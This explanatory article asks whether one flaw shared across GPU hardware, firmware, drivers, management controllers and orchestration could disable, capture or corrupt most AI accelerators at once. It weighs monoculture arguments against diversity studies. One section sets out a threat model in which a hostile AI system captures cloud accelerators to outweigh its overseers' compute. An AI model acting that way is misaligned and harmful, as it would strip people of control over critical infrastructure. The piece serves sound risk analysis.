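# Could one flaw affect most AI chips at once? Shared hardware, firmware and software across the major AI clouds

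## What an AI data centre runs on, and what a shared flaw is

An AI data centre is a building full of servers that train and run AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A few large cloud companies own much of the world's supply of accelerators and rent part of it to other firms. These companies buy many of the same chips and control them with much of the same software. This raises the question of whether one flaw in a shared part could stop or corrupt most of the world's AI chips at once, or let an attacker take control of them.

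"Most" here means more than half of the computing power, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs (a 2022 model) that would supply the same computing power.

The question matters to arguments about AI risk because people often count computing power, or "compute", as a defence against a hostile AI system. Legitimate companies have far more compute than such a system could easily obtain, so they could run more AI systems against it than it could run against them. A flaw shared by the companies' accelerators could remove that advantage or give it to the hostile system.

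### One server, layer by layer

Nvidia's DGX B300 server is a convenient example because it comes with most of its software already installed. Its main parts are eight B300 GPUs, two ordinary Intel processors, network cards and a small separate computer for remote management (Nvidia, 2025). The big clouds often build their own servers around the same GPUs and choose some of the software themselves, so the DGX is a better guide to the kinds of hardware and software layers involved than to what any one company runs.

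The accelerator and its memory form the bottom layer. Each B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which holds the model's parameters and the data passing through them during a job. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security features of Nvidia's H100, points out that code and data must be unencrypted in this memory while the GPU works on them. A defect in the chip or its memory can therefore expose or alter the work of every program above it. Nobody can patch silicon after manufacture, but engineers can sometimes work around a defect in software. Otherwise, the owner has to replace the part or accept the defect.

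*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in the device when the power is off. It runs beneath the operating system, which mostly cannot verify what the firmware reports. A single GPU contains several small processors, each with its own firmware. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 starts. One of its small processors, the Foundation Security Processor, boots first. The driver on the host computer then sends it more firmware, and the security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on each file before launching the processor that manages the rest of the chip. This check blocks files that Nvidia did not sign, but it does not detect mistakes in signed files, so a flawed file goes into every GPU that loads the same release.

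Bad firmware can stop all the software above it from using the hardware. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid) warns that a successful attack on firmware could leave a machine inoperable, perhaps permanently, or until the original manufacturer reprograms it.

The management controller, usually called a BMC (baseboard management controller), is the small separate computer mentioned above. In *nvidia-pcm*, Singh (2026), an Nvidia engineer, describes it as an embedded processor with its own Linux-based firmware, independent of the server's main operating system. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that it works even when the server is shut down. Operators need it because they cannot send a technician to every machine that hangs. An administrator can use the BMC of a DGX B300 to switch the server on or off, reset it, update its firmware, or open a remote console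 that works like a keyboard and screen plugged into the front. If fewer than three of the server's twelve power supplies are working, only the BMC is still available.

An attacker who controls a BMC can disable security features, alter data on attached drives and spread malicious instructions across the network, according to NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that an attacker can also cause physical damage by changing voltage settings. Nvidia advises customers to keep the BMC's port on an isolated, firewalled network. Larger systems have more than one such controller. For a rack-scale machine, Lenovo lists one on the compute trays, another on the switch trays that link the GPUs, and a power management controller on the power shelves.

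The kernel, the core of the host's operating system (usually Linux), has full rights over the machine's memory and devices. Programs use the GPU through the driver, privileged software on the host, and an important part of the driver runs inside the kernel. A bug in that part can crash the whole server or give an ordinary program the kernel's powers. Servers with quite different chips may also run the same driver. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a university cluster with 880 Nvidia GPUs from four hardware generations and lists a single driver version for it.

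Cloud companies rent their machines to customers, called tenants, whose programs often run alongside those of other tenants. A hypervisor keeps tenants apart by dividing one physical server into separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers are a lighter method. A container is a packaged program that brings only its own files and libraries and relies on the host's kernel for the rest (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use a GPU. It comes installed on the DGX B300 and is also in Nvidia's software list for the older DGX H100.

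A container escape is a break-out from a container to the host it runs on. All containers on a host share one kernel, so an attacker who escapes with full rights can usually reach the other containers. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine controls only that virtual machine and must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Gu and colleagues tested a virtual machine setup, with one whole GPU assigned to one virtual machine and the driver running inside it.

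Whoever controls the hypervisor or the host can pause, move or delete what runs on top. Cloud providers can limit this control with confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt a tenant's data so that even the provider's administrators cannot read it. These features protect only against spying and tampering, and Gu and colleagues state that an attacker who controls the host can still deny service at will.

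Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to servers across a cluster, tracks the state of each server, and restarts jobs elsewhere when one fails. It sits near the top of the software stack and has little direct contact with firmware, but anyone who controls it can stop the jobs on every server in the cluster or start their own. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service supports up to 100,000 servers in one cluster, enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs or 1.6 million Trainium chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025). Google Cloud has announced a version of its own service in which one control plane, the part that directs the servers, manages a million chips on 256,000 servers in several regions. These are advertised maximums, and a typical cluster is much smaller.

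Many operators also install a security agent on each host, a program that watches for signs of intrusion. The agent has to monitor everything else on the machine, so it often has kernel-level rights, and its maker updates it frequently because attacks change. It can stop any program on the host or crash the host itself, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did to millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

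A fault in one layer often spreads to others. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at Meta, examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years of one AI platform. In 49% of them, a fault had crossed between layers (hardware, firmware, management software and orchestration). Tickets that involved all four layers took 36.5 days to resolve on average, against 5.5 days for those confined to one. Part of the difficulty is that the management software may correctly diagnose one fault and start an automatic repair while the orchestration software starts a conflicting repair for another. The tickets record everyday breakdowns on one company's machines, so they don't show what an attack would do.

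### Monoculture and common-mode failure

A flaw is a mistake in a component's design or code. When a flaw with security consequences becomes known, it normally receives a CVE, a public identifier that vendors and customers use to refer to the same problem. The vendor then issues a patch, and each operator has to install it.

A monoculture is a population of machines that run the same component, so a flaw in that component is present in all of them. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) warn in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* that one vulnerability can lead to the compromise of every computer running the vulnerable software. The term always applies to a particular component, so two clouds with different hypervisors and the same GPU driver are a monoculture for driver flaws but not for hypervisor flaws.

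Monocultures arise because maintaining one shared design takes less work than maintaining many. Singh gives a small example from Nvidia's BMC firmware. Servers in one product family often share 90% or more of their hardware design, yet each variant used to need its own firmware image, with its own tests and release schedule. Nvidia now builds a single image that detects at start-up which variant it is running on. This leaves fewer versions to test and patch, but a mistake in the common image reaches every variant.

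In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several systems fail together. To see why engineers worry about this, suppose each of three clouds has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If a single shared cause accounts for all of the risk, the chance is 1%, which is ten thousand times higher and no better than with one supplier.

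Monoculture describes what machines contain, while a common-mode failure is an event. A monoculture can last for decades without a common-mode failure. Machines with no hardware, firmware or software in common can still fail together because they depend on the same power line, or because one stolen password gives access to all of them.

### Three harms

The simplest harm is an outage, in which the accelerators stop working. It may last minutes if a restart clears the problem, or months if the flaw has destroyed firmware and someone must repair or replace each board. A crude flaw is enough to cause an outage, since crashing a machine takes less skill than controlling it.

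In a takeover, somebody other than the owner controls the accelerators. The intruder might copy the models stored on them, run other programs, or lock the owner out. A flaw that only crashes the chips is not enough for a takeover, because the intruder has to gain control of them. The intruder also has to keep that control once the owner notices, and the owner can usually still cut the power. A takeover of many chips may therefore end in an outage when their owners shut them down.

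Silent corruption leaves the accelerators running but makes their results wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues list it among the known problems in large clusters, where faulty hardware sometimes makes errors that ordinary checks miss. An attacker might also cause it deliberately. Because nothing visibly breaks, the damage can build up for a long time. A company that discovers it late has to work out which models it trained on the affected machines and whether it can trust any of them.

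### Three conditions

A single flaw must meet three conditions to cause any of these harms in most accelerators at once. People who disagree about the danger mostly disagree about how often a flaw could meet all three.

1. The flaw is present in them. A shared supplier does not settle this. The machines must run an affected version of the component, in a configuration where the flaw matters.
2. An attacker or an update can reach it in them. Some flaws are open to anyone on the internet. Others are open only to a tenant who already has a program on the same host, or to someone inside the management network. An update needs no attacker, because it can carry a new flaw to every machine that installs it and set it off there.
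3. It takes effect before operators can respond. They can install a patch, disconnect machines or halt an update. Many use a staged rollout, which means sending an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. An attacker can try to defeat such measures by spreading quietly and striking everywhere at a chosen moment.

The share of the world's AI computing power that a flaw hits is the product of three shares: how much of the total has the flaw, how much of that an attacker can reach, and how much of the reachable part operators fail to protect in time. If 80% of accelerators by computing power have the flaw, an attacker can reach half of those, and operators protect a quarter of the reachable ones in time, the flaw hits 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 of the total, or 30%. That would be a disaster for many companies, but it is well short of most of the total. If the three shares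 were equal, each would have to exceed 79% for the flaw to hit more than half. A flaw in a very common component is therefore not enough by itself, and a strong defence at any one of the three points can keep the total below half.

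## The case that one flaw could disable or capture most AI chips

Security researchers worked out this argument for Windows PCs more than twenty years ago. People who worry about AI chips have mostly reused it, substituting Nvidia's GPUs and their software for Microsoft's operating system.

### The 2003 argument about Microsoft

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that most of the world's computers were open to the same viruses at the same time because they ran Windows. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The seven authors, who included Rebecca Bace and Bruce Schneier, were well-known security specialists. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, published the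 report.

They thought that an attack could threaten a whole society in two ways. It could hit a unique and indispensable machine, such as one that runs air traffic control, or it could spread from machine to machine faster than anyone could stop it. A country can assign experts to protect a few unique machines, but not millions of ordinary ones. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently spread through Windows computers at high speed because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Identical machines share the same flaws, so an attacker has to find a flaw and write the attack only once, and can then attack each further machine with almost no extra effort.

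The paper also distinguishes redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping spare machines that can do the same job. It works well against random faults, since a spare seldom breaks at the same time as the original. But spares with the same weakness "cannot help if an attack can reach them all". Diversification means running more than one kind of machine. An AI company that rents Nvidia GPUs from three clouds has redundancy, but it has diversification only to the extent that the clouds run different hardware, firmware or software.

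Market share was only part of their case against Microsoft. They also estimated that its products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. That figure depends on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, so it is closer to a guess than a count. Their point about slow repair had better support. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days in 2003, and the patch that would have stopped Slammer was six months old when the worm struck. Many home users lacked the skill to keep up. Operators of critical systems, who had the skill, did not dare to install patches casually because a bad patch could also stop the system.

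Their central recommendation was that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. Under such a cap, a flaw confined to one operating system could never affect most of the machines. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interface specifications, so that other companies could build replacements for its components, and to offer its Office programs on rival systems. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, which would leave two monopolies in place of one. They wrote that their comments "would apply to any entity with similar dominance".

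Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the report came out. Three years later he said that the risk had not changed but that he felt "total vindication" at the direction Microsoft was taking, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). By then Microsoft had adopted some of the tactics that researchers recommended for making copies of its code differ from one another, eWeek reported.

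### The comparison with living things

The idea of making copies differ came from biology. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley pointed out that fire or disease can more easily ruin an ecosystem dominated by a few species, and that endangered animals with little genetic variety suffer from poor health. Manufacturers try to make every copy of a computer or program identical. Forrest and her colleagues acknowledged that this makes software behave the same everywhere and helps engineers find and fix mistakes. But an attack developed on one machine will probably work on thousands of others because they are identical. If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to one machine, only the most valuable sites would be worth the effort, and their owners could afford stronger protection.

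Their remedy was to "avoid unnecessary consistency". Much of a program's internal layout has no effect on what the program does, so it can vary at random from copy to copy. To test this, they altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, to add random padding to the memory where a program keeps temporary data. A known attack on a Linux printing program depended on exact distances within that memory, and it failed against the altered copy. Running times for two other programs barely changed. Defeating one attack is only a small demonstration. They also acknowledged that random layout cannot remove a mistake in what a program is designed to do, because every working copy must follow the same design.

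Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, took the comparison further by measuring diversity. They cited the Irish potato famine, which was worse because so much of the crop was a single variety, and the Gros Michel banana, which a fungus nearly wiped out. They then borrowed a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, which converts unequal market shares into the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four types with a quarter of the market each score 4, and a perfect monoculture scores 1.

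Desktop operating systems scored 1.39 in June 2013. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored even lower, at 1.27, because nearly all of them ran Linux. Supercomputers are the closest older equivalent of AI clusters, and their owners settled on Linux, which is free and open, without a monopolist pushing them to. The measure depends heavily on what counts as a type. When Hernandez-Castro and Rossman treated every version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux as unrelated, the desktop score rose to 3.97. They thought the true figure was closer to 1.39 because the versions share so much code. Anyone who counts AI chips must likewise decide whether two generations of Nvidia GPU are one type or two.

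### From Windows to AI chips

The AI version of the argument comes from several directions, and its holders have different attackers in mind.

In the simplest version of the case, the attacker is an ordinary criminal or a malicious customer. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a program break out of its container and take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw as a "systemic risk to the AI ecosystem", because every big cloud company sells AI services that depend on the toolkit. It was the second such flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year. Eclypsium, another security company, also wrote that the flaw put shared GPU infrastructure at risk across the industry. Both companies sell protection against such flaws, and Wiz did not estimate how many chips an attacker could have reached. The disclosure is good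 evidence that one mistake can be present at many providers at once, but much weaker evidence that one attacker could have used it against all of them. The padding that Forrest and her colleagues tried would not have stopped the attack, because the mistake lay in how the toolkit's parts work together and had nothing to do with memory layout.

A flaw low in the software stack can expose systems that run different software higher up. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) models a network in which an attacker who takes over an operating system also controls every application running on it. By the same logic, two AI companies with entirely different training software could fall to the same attack if both depend on the same GPU driver.

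Other writers focus on what states could do. In 2025 some US policymakers wanted AI chips to contain tracking features or a switch for disabling them remotely. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied to both sides in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's GPUs had such controls and wrote that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without these features, but the reasoning is the same as Geer's. If every chip contained a disabling switch, a government that ordered its use or a spy who stole the means to operate it could reach them all. Even a temporary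 stoppage would matter to a state, since governments increasingly run their own work on AI chips. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute "a national security priority" for the United States.

Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that AI speeds up both the discovery of flaws and their exploitation. They expect this to raise systemic risk where institutions share infrastructure and service providers, because attack and defence can move faster than people can respond. An IMF blog post, which the business group EACCNY republished, describes "one vulnerability rippling across many institutions". The IMF is writing about banks, so applying its warning to AI chips is an inference, though a small one, because both rely on a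 few large clouds.

In the most extreme case, the attacker is an AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Concentrated Compute as a Cybersecurity Risk*, an online encyclopedia entry rather than research, describes a feedback loop in which captured AI infrastructure helps the attacker find flaws that give it access to the rest. Capturing chips would help such an attacker much more than disabling them. Suppose the legitimate companies have 100 units of computing power and a hostile AI system has 1. If it disables half of their chips, they still have 50 times as much computing power as it does. If it captures that half and can run on it, it has 51 units and they have 50. To match the companies' computing power, the system would have to disable 99% of their chips but capture only about half.

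### What sharing does to the odds

Reliability engineers have a standard way to put numbers on shared causes. They split the failure rate of each component into failures that strike it alone and failures that strike the whole group together. The beta factor, β, is the second part as a fraction of the total:

β = shared failure rate ÷ (separate failure rate + shared failure rate)

Lagos and Ávila (2026) note in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that this is still the default model in safety standards such as IEC 61508. They give 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed backup equipment, with higher values where components share a design, an environment or maintenance. They label 20% "poorly separated".

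Suppose five clouds of equal size each have a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five are compromised in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If β is instead one fifth, each cloud has a 4% chance of being compromised on its own, and a shared event has a 1% chance of compromising all five. The chance that all five are compromised is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04⁵, or almost exactly 1 in 100, which is about 32,000 times higher than if the risks were independent.

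| Clouds compromised in a year | Independent risks | One fifth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.7% |
| One | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| Two | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Three | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Four | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 1.0% |
| Average number | 0.25 | 0.248 |

Sharing a risk hardly changes the average number of compromised clouds, but it makes small accidents less likely and the largest ones more likely, which statisticians call a fatter tail. An insurer who looked only at the average would see almost no difference between the two columns. A long run of years without any compromise would not reveal the shared risk either, because such years are slightly more common when clouds share it.

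The same arithmetic supports what Geer and his co-authors wrote about redundancy. A sixth cloud would make total failure 20 times less likely if the risks were independent, but with the shared risk the chance stays at 1 in 100 however many clouds there are. Even with a β of 1%, the bottom of the range for well-designed equipment, all five clouds fail together about once in 2,000 years, 1,600 times as often as with independent risks.

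These ratios overstate the danger to *most* chips, because three clouds out of five would already count as most. The chance that at least three are disabled or captured in a year rises from about 1 in 860 to about 1 in 94. This roughly ninefold increase is serious but far smaller than 32,000-fold.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared event affects every component, but real flaws often affect only some. Lagos and Ávila compare it with a model in which each shared event hits each component with some fixed probability. Suppose a dangerous shared flaw appears once every four years on average and has a 20% chance of compromising each of the five clouds. Each cloud is still compromised about once in 20 years, and any two clouds are as closely linked as before. But a single flaw now compromises all five only once in 12,500 years. It compromises at least three about once in 70 years,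 which is slightly worse than once in 100 years under the beta-factor model. The case for worrying about most chips therefore holds under both models, but the case for worrying about all of them depends heavily on how completely the clouds share a flaw.

### The facts the argument needs

The real clouds would share a risk worth worrying about only if one flaw were present in more than half of the world's AI computing power, an attacker could reach it there, and the attack would take effect before operators could respond. The arithmetic above doesn't show that these conditions hold.

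Slammer spread between Windows machines over the internet. Rival companies do not connect their GPU servers to one another this way, so an attack would have to reach them by another path, such as rented machines at every provider, a remote management system, or an update from a common supplier.

The 2003 report argued that rich countries had mostly succeeded in protecting their few unique and valuable computers, and that the danger lay with home users who knew nothing about security. AI data centres have expensive equipment and full-time security staff, so on that description they belong with the protected computers. Extending the argument to them also requires assuming that a shared flaw could get past several expert teams at nearly the same time.

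## The case that a shared stack is less dangerous than it looks

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report on Microsoft, told eWeek in 2006 that the threat of a cascading failure was "even truer today". In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monocultures dangerous but now saw three flaws in the original analysis. It overstated how alike computers are, played down the cost of diversity, and overestimated how much diversity two or three suppliers can provide. Geer, the report's first author, granted in ACM Queue that whether identical computers help or harm security is a real and puzzling question.

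The critics have four main arguments, and each could be right even if the others are wrong.

### A flaw can be present without being reachable

Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which infected between 1 million and 10 million of the more than one billion computers it could have infected, or about 1% at most. The rest ran the same operating system but had different firewalls, antivirus programs, patches and settings.

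Two computer scientists at Cornell University, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, took this further in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), which says that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". They had run a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to buy only desktop computers with virtually identical software. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three kinds of attack because a monoculture affects each differently.

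| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical machines | Effect of diverse machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps the defender, because experts can perfect one setup | Helps the attacker, because some machine is probably set up badly |
| Technology | A mistake in the software's design or code | Helps the attacker, because one attack works everywhere | Helps the defender |
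| Trust | One machine accepting requests from another that it should not trust | Gives the attacker fewer kinds of machine to try first | Helps the attacker, who can start from whichever machine is weakest |

Sharing a part exposes two AI clouds to the same attack only if the attack exploits a flaw in the part itself. Amazon's and Google's engineers make their configuration mistakes separately, and the companies have little reason to set up their servers to trust each other's. Even if both companies run a driver with the same flaw, an attacker still has to find a way into each.

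This argument is weaker for AI chips than for PCs. The variety that limited Storm existed because many homes and offices around the world had set up their computers separately. A few companies own much of the world's AI computing power, and each has good reason to set up its own servers the same way. An attacker who gets past one company's defences may find the same setup on a large share of the world's accelerators. Companies that copy a chip maker's recommended settings would also share any mistake in them.

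The workshop did not study servers in depth, but Schneider warned that hypervisors add another monoculture and are an especially rewarding target. In *CS5412*, a set of Cornell lecture slides, Birman later applied the same three kinds of attack to cloud computing and noted that popular components tend to become standard across the industry.

### One design gets more scrutiny, and one fix serves everyone

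Schneier thought that one operating system run by experts was far safer than two run by less expert administrators. Participants in the Air Force workshop similarly recommended going ahead with identical desktops, because they believed that configuration mistakes were the main weakness of computers at the time. They had no data on how common such mistakes were, but suggested that the NSA could check.

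Identical machines can also warn one another of attacks. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposed that many copies of one program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, with any copy that detects something alerting the rest. AI clouds could do much the same through their common supplier. If one cloud detects an attack on Nvidia's driver and reports it, Nvidia can write one fix for all of them.

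Birman and Schneider recommended combining a monoculture with random layouts of the kind that Forrest and her colleagues had tried, as Windows Vista already did for the operating system. Experts still have only one design to maintain. An attacker who guesses the layout wrong usually crashes the program instead of taking it over, so the defence turns some takeovers into outages. This is less useful to an air force in combat, which needs its computers to keep working, than to someone who fears that a hostile AI system will capture accelerators, because the system gains much more from running on chips than from stopping them.

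The main problem with the scrutiny argument is that attackers study popular products too. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk popular products carry because they attract more attacks and let infections spread faster. The workshop also expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software itself once uniform settings had removed the easier targets. Extra scrutiny therefore helps only if defenders find the flaws first, and a single fix protects only the machines whose operators have installed it.

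### Different products often share mistakes

Engineers have long used N-version programming to try to make critical software safer. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions together and accepts the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, so that most are right when one is wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a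 program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a line. A shared classroom does not explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities.

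The same data also show that diversity helped a great deal. The average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and two identical copies of it would have failed together on all 702. Two different programs failed together on only 13 inputs on average, about a 54-fold reduction. If their failures had been independent, the average would have been about 0.4, a reduction of almost 2,000-fold. One poor program accounts for half of the 702, but without it the reduction from diversity is still at least 25-fold.

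Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, against a prediction of 115. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

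Using different programming languages did not prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the 387. Any two sound programs can outvote one like that, but voting does not correct a mistake that two of the three share.

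*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models, many of them small or several generations old. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or prompts, but no mixture beat the best single model. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a program must accept. This is a problem for security because attackers look for unusual inputs that programmers handled badly.

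Programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone, according to a model by Eckhardt and Lee that Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. For two programs A and B, it gives

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has an even chance of failing on any of them but never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Independence predicts that both will fail on 0.0025%, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. The covariance can also be negative. Ghanem notes that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, do better than independence. This favours pairing chips with very different designs over pairing two similar GPUs.

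These experiments weaken the case for diversity but don't refute it. No input made most of the programs fail in either version of the missile experiment. In 1986 the worst input made 8 of the 27 programs fail, and in 2026 only 21 of the 48 programs ever failed. But the programs were tiny compared with a GPU driver, and a cloud company has fewer than 27 suppliers of AI chips to choose from.

Mark Stamp's column *Risks of Monoculture* appeared in Communications of the ACM in March 2004, after the Blaster worm had infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in under a month. He argued that if every copy of a program had substantially different code, an attacker would probably have to write several attacks even if every copy contained the same type of flaw. Stamp favoured diversity on balance, but he conceded that its benefits are hard to measure and that varied copies are harder to maintain.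 Diversity also cannot protect against a flaw in a protocol that all machines must follow to communicate, because the flaw affects every product that implements the protocol correctly.

### Diversity can add weak members

Schneier warned that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so each new kind of machine gives attackers another way in. According to another column in Communications of the ACM, diversity improves reliability only if the system keeps working when one part fails, the parts don't bring each other down, their designs are fundamentally different, and they work well together. The column concluded that the computer systems of the time did not seem to meet these conditions. AI clouds do better on the first, because a customer can often move a job to another provider that has spare chips.

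Chen and colleagues tested the effect of weak members in a simulation of a company network. The network had three servers and ten groups of 200 office computers. Each application, software library and operating system came in either one version or ten, and each version had a set chance of containing a flaw. A simulated attacker broke in from outside, took over operating systems where it could and spread to other computers. The researchers averaged the results of 100 runs.

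| Chance of a flaw in the single version | Chance of a flaw in each of ten versions | Compromised applications with ten versions, compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | About the same |
| 10% | 20% | 1.5 times as many |
| 20% | 10% | 39% fewer |

Replacing one good product with ten poor ones made the network less safe. This is a concern for AI chips if Nvidia's rivals have had less time and money to find flaws in their own products.

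The simulation weakens the case for diversity less than the table suggests. In the two lower rows, the attacker already had a working attack for every flaw, so facing ten versions did not hinder it. In a separate set of runs, the researchers gave the attacker only two working attacks per program. Ten versions still made little difference, because only about two of them contained a flaw, but protection improved as the number of versions rose beyond ten.

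The top row of the table is an average over many runs, so it can also hide a large difference in how often most of the machines are compromised at once, which is the danger that Geer and his co-authors described. As the attacker gained more working attacks, damage rose in sudden jumps in the monoculture but gradually in the diverse network.

Both sides can be right about weak members. Suppose two clouds run the same software, which has a 5% chance each year of a disastrous flaw that would compromise both. One cloud then switches to a different product with a 10% chance of such a flaw. If the two risks are now independent, the chance that at least one cloud is compromised rises from 5% to 14.5%, but the chance that both are falls from 5% to 0.5%. The switch is worse for a customer who depends on that cloud, but better for someone who fears losing most of the world's AI chips at once.

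Chen and colleagues also simulated defenders who change their mix of software over time. Changing it in response to detected attacks usually worked much better than changing it on a schedule. Scheduled changes helped only when they were very frequent and covered much of the network. An AI cloud could copy this only in part, because it can replace some of its software during an attack but not its GPUs.

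### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that a shared flaw can be dangerous and that diversity has costs. What divides them is mostly a set of factual questions about AI clouds, and the studies above examined office networks and small programs instead. Even the basic term lacks an agreed test. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination*, points out that there is no specific measure or threshold for when an IT monoculture exists. The questions below concern the three conditions that a flaw must meet to hit most accelerators, and the quality of the alternatives:

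- **How alike are the clouds in practice?** Each company may have replaced or heavily modified the risky parts. On the other hand, products with different brand names may contain the same code.
- **Can one attacker reach several companies' machines at about the same time?** The barriers that stopped Storm might not stop a supplier's update or a program on a rented server.
- **Do operators install a shared fix before attackers use the flaw?** If they do, having one supplier is an advantage. If they don't, a published fix may show attackers where to look.
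- **Are the alternatives as secure as the product they would replace?** A weaker alternative can still make a simultaneous failure less likely, but its users pay for that with more frequent failures of their own.

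## How much the major clouds really share

Roughly two thirds of advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, according to the best public estimates. These come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers chip sales from company accounts, price reports and analysts' figures. People who compare Nvidia today with Microsoft in 2003 often assume that the share is nearly all.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold accelerators with the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of that total, which makes its share about 65%. Google and Amazon made most of the rest. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost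 4 million of those to TPUs.

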